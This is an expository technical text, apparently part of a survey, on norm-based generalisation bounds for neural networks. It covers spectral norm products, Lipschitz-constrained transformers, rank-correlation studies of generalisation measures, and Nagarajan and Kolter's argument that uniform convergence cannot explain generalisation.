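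Even before training starts, the product of spectral norms far exceeds the factor by which the network lengthens a typical input. The standard initialisation for ReLU layers draws the entries of an $h\times h$ matrix from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2/h$. Each of the $h$ units then receives a signal whose average square is $2/h$ times the squared length of the input, and the ReLU removes half of that on average. Summed over the units, this leaves the length of a typical input about the same. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. For a large matrix with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation $s$, it is close to $2s\sqrt h$, which here is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Fifty such layers have a norm product of about $10^{22.6}$, although a typical signal leaves the last layer about as long as it entered the first.

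Using the initial weights as reference matrices makes the correction factor zero at the start of training, but it does not help for long. Suppose training moves every layer by the same amount, measured as the sum of the row lengths of the weight change divided by the layer's spectral norm. With fifty layers, 60,000 examples and $B/\gamma=1$, this amount must stay below about $2\times10^{-23}$ for the main term to be less than 1, even without its constants. For comparison, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a weight by up to about $6\times10^{-8}$ of its value.

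Trained layers are also not fully aligned with one another. Neyshabur and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer network with 1,000 units per layer, trained on MNIST. They split the network at each hidden layer into a lower and an upper block, and compared the Frobenius norm of the combined blocks with the product of the blocks' separate norms. The product was larger by a factor of at most about $4\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the layer width, or 126 for this network. If the layers had interacted more weakly, small changes to the weights could have had large effects on the output. Assuming a limit of this kind and two conditions on the activations, they proved a bound that grows linearly with depth for suitably small noise. The bound applies to the average error of networks with noise added to their weights, and it still depends on the number of parameters.

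The bound also does not account for regularities in the data. Pitas and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images. One was an ordinary sample, and in the other two, half of the images were shifted or slightly deformed copies of the other half. A convolutional network handles shifts well by design, and its generalisation gap was smaller on the shifted data than on ordinary data at the same spectral complexity divided by margin. The copies are not independent examples, so the bound should strictly use $n=5{,}000$, which makes it about 1.4 times larger even though the measured gap was smaller.

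They also derived a bound for *locally connected* layers, which process small patches of the image as convolutional layers do but learn separate weights for each position. Apart from logarithms, it has the same form as their bound for convolutional layers, so it does not reflect the benefit that sharing one filter across positions is generally thought to have on images. This comparison concerns one way of writing the bound, and a bound using a different norm might still distinguish the two kinds of layer.

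### Training with a limit on the norms

If the product is too large for ordinary networks, we can try to keep it small during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) does this in a series of experiments that ends with a language model. The paper measures each layer by a spectral norm rescaled for the layer's shape. The rescaling doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same shape.

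The size of the bound depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the common choice, does not limit the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the step size $\eta$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each step shrinks the matrix by a factor of $1-\lambda\eta$ and then adds at most $\eta$ to its norm. The norm $w$ therefore cannot grow past $1/\lambda$, the solution of $w=w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$. One can also limit the norm directly after each step, either by rescaling the whole matrix or by reducing only the singular values above the limit.

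Two fully connected networks both reached 45% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a norm product of 7,618.8, while the one trained with Muon and capped singular values had a norm product of 15.2, about 500 times smaller. Making the Muon network misclassify images also required larger changes to them. So a large norm product is partly a result of the training method and is not necessary for the task.

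A small norm product does not by itself give a useful bound, because the bound also depends on the second factor in the formula above. Newhouse and colleagues compared ways of limiting the weights on a network with three weight matrices and a hidden width of 256. If all the singular values in each layer of a network this shape are equal, the correction factor can be as large as about 790. With 50,000 examples, the second factor is then about 2.5, whatever the norm product. Capping the largest singular values makes the remaining ones relatively larger and so tends to raise the second factor. A useful bound would need both small norms and low rank.

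To guarantee that small changes to an image do not alter the prediction, researchers have built image classifiers in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares the available designs on accuracy, memory, training time and the strength of that guarantee. Limiting the Lipschitz constant is harder for transformers. *LipShiFT*, which presents a design for image transformers with a limited Lipschitz constant, notes that this kind of training acts as a strong regulariser and restricts the weights of successive layers.

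Newhouse and colleagues trained language models under such limits. They started from a well-tuned recipe for a transformer with 145 million parameters and changed the parts that have no finite Lipschitz constant. They removed the normalisation layers, divided the dot products in attention by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and replaced each residual sum $x+h(x)$ with a weighted average that gives $h(x)$ weight $1/N$ in a network with $N$ layers. With this average, a branch $h$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 does not increase the network's Lipschitz constant. The modified model diverged without limits on the weights, but trained stably with a limit on every matrix.

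The table gives the share of held-out tokens that each model predicted correctly. The Lipschitz bound is an upper limit computed from the weight norms.

| Model | Largest norm allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms scaled down | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Singular values capped (hard) | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Singular values capped (soft) | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
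| Norms scaled down | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Norms scaled down, four times the training text | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.6%, against 3.8% for the ordinary model (geometric means). No model in the table came close to ordinary accuracy with a bound below $10^{105}$. A smaller model, with 2 million parameters, did better on the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than the usual reference model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the reference may not have been tuned carefully.

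The bound grows so quickly because the Lipschitz constant of attention increases with the length of the token vectors. If the weight matrices can stretch their inputs, the maximum possible length grows from layer to layer, and the constants of the attention layers compound with depth. *LipsFormer*, an earlier transformer built from Lipschitz-continuous parts, reaches 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but its training does not limit the weight matrices. When Newhouse and colleagues used LipsFormer in the language experiment, they obtained a bound of $10^{130}$ and an accuracy of 30.1%.

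The models' activations are far smaller than these worst-case bounds allow. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was larger than 160, about a thousandth of the largest activation in the ordinary transformer.

A small Lipschitz constant may reduce accuracy less than the 21.2% figure suggests. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by a number greater than 1 shrinks its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, but cross-entropy also depends on how large the differences between scores are. A network that cannot produce large differences has a higher loss even when it ranks the tokens correctly, and training then adjusts it to reduce that loss instead of its errors. Newhouse and colleagues did not rescale the scores in this way, but suggest that changing the scale during training might help.

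## Comparisons across thousands of trained networks

A bound that is far too large could still be useful for comparing networks. If it overstated every network's generalisation gap by the same factor of a billion, the network with the smaller bound would still have the smaller gap. Researchers test this by training many networks in different ways, computing a generalisation measure for each and checking whether the measure ranks the networks in order of their gaps.

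Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the most influential test of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven *hyperparameters* (settings chosen before training): depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser. They tried three values of each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three layers plus a final layer, giving 7, 13 or 25 weight matrices. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They trained more than 10,000 networks and computed over 40 measures.

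They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few networks that never did. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach this loss.

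All the networks used batch normalisation, which makes the raw norm product arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiplied each normalisation layer's fixed scaling factors into the weights of the layer before it, and only then computed the measures.

### Two scores for a ranking

*Kendall's τ* is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as $+1$ if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and as $-1$ if it has the smaller gap. Suppose three networks have gaps of 5, 8 and 10 percentage points and measures of 2, 7 and 4. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so $\tau=(1+1-1)/3=1/3$. A perfect ranking has $\tau=1$, a random one has $\tau$ near 0 and a reversed one has $\tau=-1$. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

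A measure can get a good τ by tracking a single hyperparameter. In these experiments, deeper networks had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and at random when the depths were equal, would have $\tau=0.362$.

Their *granulated* score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. To get the score for depth, we compute τ for the three networks that share the other six settings, then average over all $3^6=729$ combinations of those settings. We score the other hyperparameters the same way, and Ψ is the average of the seven scores. The measure that tracks only depth has $\Psi=0.11$.

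For comparison, they also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10, with the scores for the other six hyperparameters averaged in one column.

| Measure | Score for depth | Other six | Ψ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.36 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.41 | −0.482 | −0.559 |
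| The same, rescaled for depth | 0.909 | −0.41 | −0.223 | 0.102 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.909 | 0.29 | 0.117 | −0.297 |
| The same, rescaled for depth | 0.913 | 0.29 | 0.378 | 0.418 |
| Path norm (squared weights) | 0.934 | 0.21 | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | −0.03 | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Sharpness | 0.824 | 0.46 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.717 | 0.45 | 0.487 | 0.714 |

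### Depth and the sign of the norm product

The spectral bound in the table resembles the one by Bartlett and colleagues, with the reference matrices set to zero. It put about 23% of the pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would have been much more accurate. Its score was negative for all seven hyperparameters. Using the initial weights as reference matrices made the scores worse, with $\tau=-0.576$ and $\Psi=-0.508$.

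Much of the failure comes from depth. A product of numbers larger than 1 grows with the number of factors. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product would be 128 for 7 matrices and about 34 million for 25. But the deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps, so the spectral bound incorrectly ranked about 95% of the pairs that differed only in depth.

To isolate the effect of depth, Jiang and colleagues also computed $L$ times the $L$-th root of the squared product. This measure ranks networks of equal depth exactly as the product does, so the other six scores stay the same. The score for depth changes sign, and τ rises from −0.559 to 0.102. But Ψ remains negative, so depth does not explain the whole failure.

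The remaining errors depend on which norm the bound uses. More dropout and higher learning rates generally made the gap smaller but the spectral norms larger, so the spectral bound scored −0.762 for dropout and −0.665 for learning rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the randomness dropout adds to training may make the norms grow. The product of Frobenius norms also scored negatively for dropout (−0.199), but it scored 0.538 for learning rate and 0.731 for weight decay, which directly penalises the squared weights. When rescaled for depth, this product did better than the path norm.

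The path norm had a positive score for every hyperparameter, but it scored much higher for depth than for the other six. Its average score for those six was 0.21, which means it ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly.

*Sharpness* measures how easily changes to the weights worsen the fit to the training data. The version in the table is the inverse of the largest change, in proportion to the size of each weight, for which the training error stays at or below 10% even in the worst direction. A network that tolerates only small changes therefore has a large sharpness. The Ψ of this measure was slightly better than that of the noisy true gap, but its τ was well below.

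On SVHN, $\Psi$ was −0.329 for the spectral bound, 0.294 for the path norm and 0.517 for sharpness, similar to the values on CIFAR-10. The stopping point mattered more than the dataset. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training on CIFAR-10 at a loss of 0.1, $\Psi$ for sharpness fell to 0.256, and the path norm had the highest $\Psi$ of all the measures, at 0.345. The spectral bound's $\Psi$ was still negative, at −0.307.

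More recent work has mostly followed the sharpness results. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a τ of 0.84 for a measure, computed from the training data alone, that roughly counts the directions in weight space in which the loss curves strongly. An approximation that needs less compute because it ignores interactions between weights has a τ of 0.68. We cannot compare these values directly with the 0.484 in the table, because τ depends on which networks are compared, and networks are easier to rank when their gaps differ widely. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) finds that its measure ranks ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 better than the alternatives. The measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports results for the value with the highest correlation, which gives the measure an advantage over those with nothing to adjust.

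### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging in Ψ because a good average can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. It argues that a theory that explains generalisation should give reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover.

Dziugaite and colleagues defined an *environment* as two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as three layers versus four. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gives 100 pairs per environment. The *sign error* is the share of pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong order of the gaps. Its average over environments corresponds to $(1-\Psi)/2$, so the path norm's Ψ of 0.311 becomes an average sign error of about 0.34. They instead used the *robust* sign error, which is the largest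 sign error over all the environments.

The study varied learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), and evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure had at least one environment in which it got the order wrong every time. A coin flip would get the order wrong half the time in every environment, so no measure beat it in the worst case.

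This test is severe because a measure that fails in one environment out of thousands gets the same robust score as one that fails in all of them. The result therefore rules out a universal measure but gives little information about which measures are useful, so Dziugaite and colleagues also reported averages and 90th percentiles and looked at each hyperparameter separately.

Norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed. The choice of norm probably matters here, because in the earlier study the product of Frobenius norms had a positive score for learning rate, while the product of spectral norms scored −0.722.

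All the measures had trouble predicting the effect of changing depth, and many failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure, based on how much random noise the weights tolerate, was reliable for the change from three layers to four but always wrong for some changes from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the small networks in the study overfitted heavily.

Changes in width barely affected the generalisation gap, because all the networks had far more parameters than they needed. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks whose gaps differed by less than the measurement noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 width environments. Jiang and colleagues had no such filter, so their scores for width partly reflect noise. Even their baseline, the true gap plus noise, scored only 0.360 for width.

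The two studies also got different results for depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure whose average was much better than chance for changes in depth, whereas several measures in the earlier study had scores above 0.8. Two thirds of the earlier study's hyperparameter combinations included dropout and none of the later study's did, and the hyperparameter ranges also differed. Both studies found that the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures do well on average and that the product of spectral norms does badly.

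In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of score to networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones. Measures that ranked the networks well on clean test images did not reliably do so on corrupted ones. Measures based on sharpness, or on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input, were among the best for choosing a network, but the leading families performed similarly and their order depended on the architecture.

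They also point out that the network with the smallest gap is not necessarily the most accurate. A network with 80% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 85%, but most users would prefer the second.

### Scoring published models without data

Norms, unlike sharpness, can be computed from the weights alone. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used this to compare hundreds of published models, mostly for images and text, without using their training or test data. Their results are observational because they did not train the models and could not control how the models differed.

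They started from the norm product and took its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Averaging over layers gives

$$\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^L\log\|W_j\|^2,$$

with either the Frobenius or the spectral norm. They then compared this number with the accuracy that the models' publishers had reported, within series of related image classifiers.

In the ResNet series (five models) and the DenseNet series (four), the Frobenius-norm and spectral-norm versions both ranked the models perfectly, with smaller norms corresponding to higher accuracy. For six VGG models, the magnitude of τ was 0.79 with the Frobenius norm and 0.93 with the spectral norm. For a larger set of 19 ResNets, it was 0.79 with both.

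These correlations are much stronger than those of Jiang and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker. A random ordering of four models matches their true ranking one time in 24. The models within a series differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any number that falls with depth will rank them well. Dividing by $L$ removes the norm product's tendency to grow with depth, much as rescaling did in the earlier study. The correlations are also with accuracy rather than the generalisation gap.

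Martin and colleagues found that the norms often could not distinguish well-trained models from badly trained ones. Models trained on too little data, for example, can have unusually small norms, an effect they call *scale collapse*. Choosing between models by their norm product would then favour the worse one.

As an alternative, Martin and colleagues measured the shape of the distribution of each matrix's squared singular values. In trained networks, the number of squared singular values of size $\lambda$ often falls roughly like $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ over some range. The exponent $\alpha$ does not change when the matrix is multiplied by a constant, and they found that its average over layers was better at identifying badly trained models. To rank good models, they weighted each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest squared singular value. For the 19 ResNets, the magnitude of τ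 rose from 0.79 to 0.89, and the error of a straight-line fit to the reported accuracies also fell. For the VGG and DenseNet models, however, the plain spectral norm gave the better fit.

A network's weights clearly contain information about its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors fitted to 120,000 small convolutional networks. The predictors explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy from simple statistics of the weights. They could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to fit the predictors. But a predictor can use any regularity in the networks it was fitted to, so its success is not evidence for the norm product or any other particular theory.

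### Changing the optimiser or the learning rate

A measure that explains test error should change little when an adjustment to the training procedure barely affects that error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, checked this by changing one training choice at a time. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and computed the path norm with squared weights.

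With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and went both up and down. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to between $10^5$ and $10^6$ for small training sets, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude. The test-error curves were similar in all three cases.

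The path norm's relation to the difficulty of the data could also reverse. Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels in a training set of 10,000 images with wrong ones. A capacity measure should rise as this share grows. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as the share grew. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. The higher path norm for random labels in earlier tests by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues may therefore depend on the training recipe.

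In a separate comparison, they quantified this instability for two datasets and three architectures. They paired networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, then computed the ratio between the measure's two values in each pair. The table gives the typical ratio, converted from the logarithms they report.

| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
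|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure scaled to the size of each weight | 1.09 |
| Product of spectral norms, rescaled for depth | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | $10^{20}$ |
| Product of spectral norms | $10^{28}$ |

Changing only the random seed accounted for little of the spread in the norm products. The product of spectral norms differed least for the shallowest architecture on CIFAR-10, typically by a factor of about 38. The rescaled product, which takes a root to undo the multiplication across layers, differed by a factor of only 2.4. The large differences in the product therefore come mostly from moderate differences in each layer that compound with depth.

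Stability alone doesn't make a good measure. The parameter count is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on training, but it ranks networks badly. Zhang and Louis also found that a PAC-Bayes measure less sensitive to training choices than the path norm had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. A bound based on the marginal likelihood, which they compute without training the network, did separate the datasets.

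One objection is that a measure *should* change with the optimiser, because different optimisers lead to different functions. The reply is that a measure should change when the predictions change, but that a large change in the measure after a harmless change to the network makes everyday comparisons misleading. However, two networks with the same test error can still make mistakes on different images and have different margins, so equal error does not prove that the change was harmless. The cleanest test would change the norms without changing the function.

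### Larger norms, identical predictions

Zhang and Louis proved that such a change is possible for *scale-invariant* networks, where multiplying all the weights by any $c>0$ leaves the function unchanged. A network is scale-invariant if, for example, a normalisation layer follows every trained matrix.

The proof compares two training runs. Let $\ell(w)$ be the training loss as a function of the vector $w$ of all the weights, so that $\ell(cw)=\ell(w)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

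$$\nabla\ell(cw)=\frac1c\,\nabla\ell(w),$$

so larger weights have smaller gradients. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and no momentum, the first run follows

$$w_t=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w_{t-1}).$$

Choose a number $\alpha$ with $1-\lambda\eta\le\alpha<1$ and define the enlarged weights $v_t=w_t/\alpha^t$. These compute the same function as $w_t$. If we divide the update by $\alpha^t$ and use the rule for the gradient, we get

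$$v_t=\frac{1-\lambda\eta}{\alpha}\,v_{t-1}-\frac{\eta}{\alpha^{2t-1}}\,\nabla\ell(v_{t-1}).$$

This is another ordinary training run, with weaker weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ at every step. When $\alpha=1-\lambda\eta$, the weight decay is zero. The two runs therefore compute the same function after every step, while the second run's weights grow exponentially relative to the first's. Zhang and Louis prove the version with momentum, extending an earlier result by Li and Arora.

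For example, suppose the first run uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, and the second run has no weight decay. After 100,000 steps, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large as the first's. With five trained matrices, its norm product is larger by a factor of $148^5$, or about $7\times10^{10}$, but both runs make the same predictions.

They confirmed this on MNIST with a fully connected network that normalises the signal after every hidden layer and keeps the last layer fixed. As they increased the growth rate, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%.

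The theorem is an objection to using norms of the raw weights, but not to the procedure of Jiang and colleagues, who folded batch normalisation into the weights first. Batch normalisation divides each unit's signal by its standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the weights, so the folded weights hardly change when the raw weights grow. Growth in the raw weights therefore cannot explain the spectral bound's poor scores. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, cannot be folded in this way because it computes a separate scaling factor for each input.

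### What a rank correlation can show about cause

These failures do not contradict any theorem. A norm-based bound is an upper limit on the test error, so a network with a larger bound can still have a smaller error. If two networks have bounds of $10^5$ and $10^{10}$, both bounds are true, but they do not show which network is better. The experiments test the further claim that differences in the norm product cause some networks to generalise better than others.

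Even a measure that ranks networks well might not affect the generalisation gap, because changing a hyperparameter could reduce both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect such cases by testing how much a measure tells us about which of two networks has the larger gap once we know one or two of the hyperparameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spectral bound scored 0.036, the path norm 0.024 and sharpness 0.054. The spectral bound scored 0.219 when no hyperparameters were known and 0.081 when the depth was known.

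This test ignores direction, so a measure that is consistently wrong scores as well as one that is consistently right. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) fits the generalisation gap to one measure of sharpness and one of complexity, and avoids this problem by checking the sign of each coefficient as well as the quality of the fit.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a norm predicts the error without causing it. A support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The length of $w$ is the inverse of the distance from the separating surface to the nearest example, and the error bound grows with that length. But doubling $w$ after training leaves every prediction unchanged, so the length by itself has no effect on the error. The length reflects how the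 data and the training rule interact, and the bound can predict the error well only while that rule is used.

Dividing the length by the margin fixes the measure in this example, because doubling $w$ doubles both. This has not been enough for deep networks. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the product of spectral norms divided by the margin had $\Psi=-0.456$, almost as bad as the product alone.

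Changing the norms during training gives more direct evidence about cause than any ranking. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Newhouse and colleagues had the same test accuracy, although one had a norm product about 500 times smaller. That is only one comparison, and the networks also had different optimisers. Jiang and colleagues warn that such experiments are hard to interpret even when the norms are the only intended difference. Penalising a norm can make training harder, and the optimiser may already keep the norm small, so an extra penalty would have no visible effect even if the norm mattered.

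## What happens as the training set grows

The main norm-based bounds divide by $\sqrt n$, so they shrink as the training set grows if the norms stay the same. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained the same architecture on training sets of different sizes and found that the norms grew with $n$. In many of their experiments, the norms grew fast enough that the bounds increased while the test error fell. They also proved that, for some simple learning problems, no bound based on the usual form of uniform convergence can explain a low test error, whichever measure of capacity it uses.

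### Norms that grow with the data

Their main experiment used a fully connected ReLU network with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. Training stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This rule brings networks trained on different amounts of data to a comparable point, and with $\gamma=10$ it keeps the training term of the bound at 0.01 or less.

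The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The Euclidean distance between the trained weights and the initial ones grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Such growth in the product takes only a modest change in each layer. If all five norms grow equally, ten times as much data makes each about 1.6 times larger. (In the experiment, the first layer grew the most.)

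Nagarajan and Kolter then evaluated the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, leaving out logarithmic factors and using the initial weights as reference matrices. Both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. A rough count of exponents gives a similar rate. The product of norms contributes $n$. The correction factor divides each layer's distance from its initial weights by the layer's spectral norm, which gives about $n^{0.4-0.2}=n^{0.2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ leaves about $n^{0.7}$. The VC bound for the same network is enormous, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

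The table uses their fitted exponents to show the effect of ten times as much training data. A dash means they give no exponent for the test error in that setting.

| Setting | Bounds multiply by | Test error multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, batch size 1 | 4.8 | 0.37 |
| The same, width 128 | 8.7 | – |
| The same, width 2,000 | 6.2 | – |
| Width 1,024, median margin as $\gamma$ | 3.0 | 0.37 |
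| Width 1,024, batch size 32 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Setting $\gamma$ to the median margin instead of 10 helps a little, because the median also grows with $n$. But half of the training examples then have margins below $\gamma$, so the training term alone is 0.5.

A better choice of reference matrices would not remove the growth. The ideal reference would be the centre of the region of weights that training reaches from a given starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent training sets, and the distance between the trained weights also grew with $n$, as it did when the two runs used the same examples in a different order. Every network on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the two ends. Training therefore reaches a region of equally good networks that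 gets wider with more data, and this width increases the capacity term in a norm-based bound.

Cross-entropy can keep falling as the scores grow, whereas squared error has its minimum at finite weights. With squared error, the distance from initialisation still grew as $n^{0.35}$ and the product of spectral norms as about $n^{0.315}$, so the loss function is not the only cause of the growth either. By the same count of exponents, this growth would roughly cancel the $1/\sqrt n$ factor, and the bound would hardly change with $n$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.38}$.

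They also considered a more mundane explanation, that a network might raise its scores in a tiny neighbourhood of each training example without moving its decision boundary. Training margins would then exceed test margins by a constant amount, and a proof that compares scores could not give a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows. But the gap between the average training and test margins fell as $n^{-0.33}$ and was well below 10 for large $n$, so this effect accounts for only a small part of the problem.

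Batch size had the largest effect on the bounds. At $n = 16{,}384$, they rose about a hundredfold as the batch size decreased, while the test error fell slightly. Smaller batches make each training step noisier, and Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that this noise accumulates in the weights without harming the predictions.

Dziugaite and colleagues, in contrast, found that most generalisation measures correctly rank networks that differ only in the size of their training set. Both findings can be true because a ranking test checks only the direction of a change. With a batch size of 32, ten times as much data lowers the bounds by 41% and the test error by 64%, so the bounds rank the two networks correctly but understate the improvement. With a batch size of 1, the bounds grow with more data and rank every such pair wrongly. A batch size of 1 is unusual in practice, so this growth is better evidence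 that the norms depend on the training recipe than that more data always makes the bounds worse.

### The smallest class that uniform convergence can use

A cleverer measure of capacity might still behave better. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this possibility by applying uniform convergence to the smallest class it could use. For a fixed $\delta$, they took a collection of typical training sets that together have probability at least $1-\delta$, and included in the class only the predictors that the training algorithm returns on these sets.

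A *two-sided* bound limits the absolute difference between test error and training error. A uniform two-sided bound must hold for every predictor in the class on every typical training set, including sets that did not produce the predictor. No uniform convergence bound for this algorithm and data source can be smaller than the best bound for this class, so if the best bound is vacuous, all of them are.

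An artificial learner shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero and a fixed rule gives the correct labels. The learner returns that rule, except that it mislabels the negative of every training input. Its test error is zero, because a new input has probability zero of being one of those $n$ points.

Let $S'$ be a training set $S$ with every input negated and given the correct label for its new value. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as typical as $S$. But the predictor learned from $S$ misclassifies every example in $S'$, and the difference between its test error and its error on $S'$ is 1.

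We cannot avoid the problem by excluding $S'$ as untypical. $S'$ is a problem only for the predictor learned from $S$, and $S$ is the same problem for the predictor learned from $S'$. To avoid all such pairs, we would have to discard one set from each, which is half of all training sets by probability, but we may discard only a fraction $\delta$.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Gradient descent on a linear classifier can produce the same failure. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, a few *signal* coordinates of each input hold the vector $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The other $D$ coordinates hold Gaussian noise $\xi$ with variance $32/D$ per coordinate, so the squared length of $\xi$ is close to 32.

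The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one step of size 1 per example to increase $y$ times the score. The result is

$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\xi_i.$$

The signal weights point in the right direction, while the noise weights are a record of the training noise.

With $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}024{,}000$, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the score for the correct label on any example. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise, which contributes about 32 more. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}=1$. Training examples therefore score about $36\pm1$, and the training error is zero. The weights don't include a new example's noise, so it scores about $4\pm1$. The test error is the probability that this score falls more than four standard deviations below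 its mean, about 3 in 100,000.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a new set $S'$. The Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as typical as the original. The memorised noise now counts against the correct label, so the classifier scores about $4-32=-28$ on every example in $S'$ and gets them all wrong.

The rest of the proof is a union bound. A random training set $S$ falls outside the chosen typical collection with probability at most $\delta$, and the same holds for $S'$. The learned classifier has a test error above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and classifies some point of $S'$ correctly with probability at most $2\delta/3$. If $\delta<1/4$, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so some $S$ avoids all four events. Its classifier has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ and an error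 of 1 on a typical set, so the two-sided bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The ordinary norm-based bound for this classifier is also vacuous. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margins are about 36, so the main term is $2\times6\times5.7/36\approx1.9$. If $D$ grows in proportion to $n$, this term never shrinks. By the theorem, more information about the noise weights cannot help, because the bound remains nearly vacuous for any collection of typical weights.

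Norm-based bounds usually give a different value for each predictor, as in nonuniform learning. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, for most training sets, even the tightest such bound for the learned classifier is also at least $1-\varepsilon$. Raising the margin threshold $\gamma$ does not solve the problem, because the guarantee on the test error then cannot be reliably below one half.

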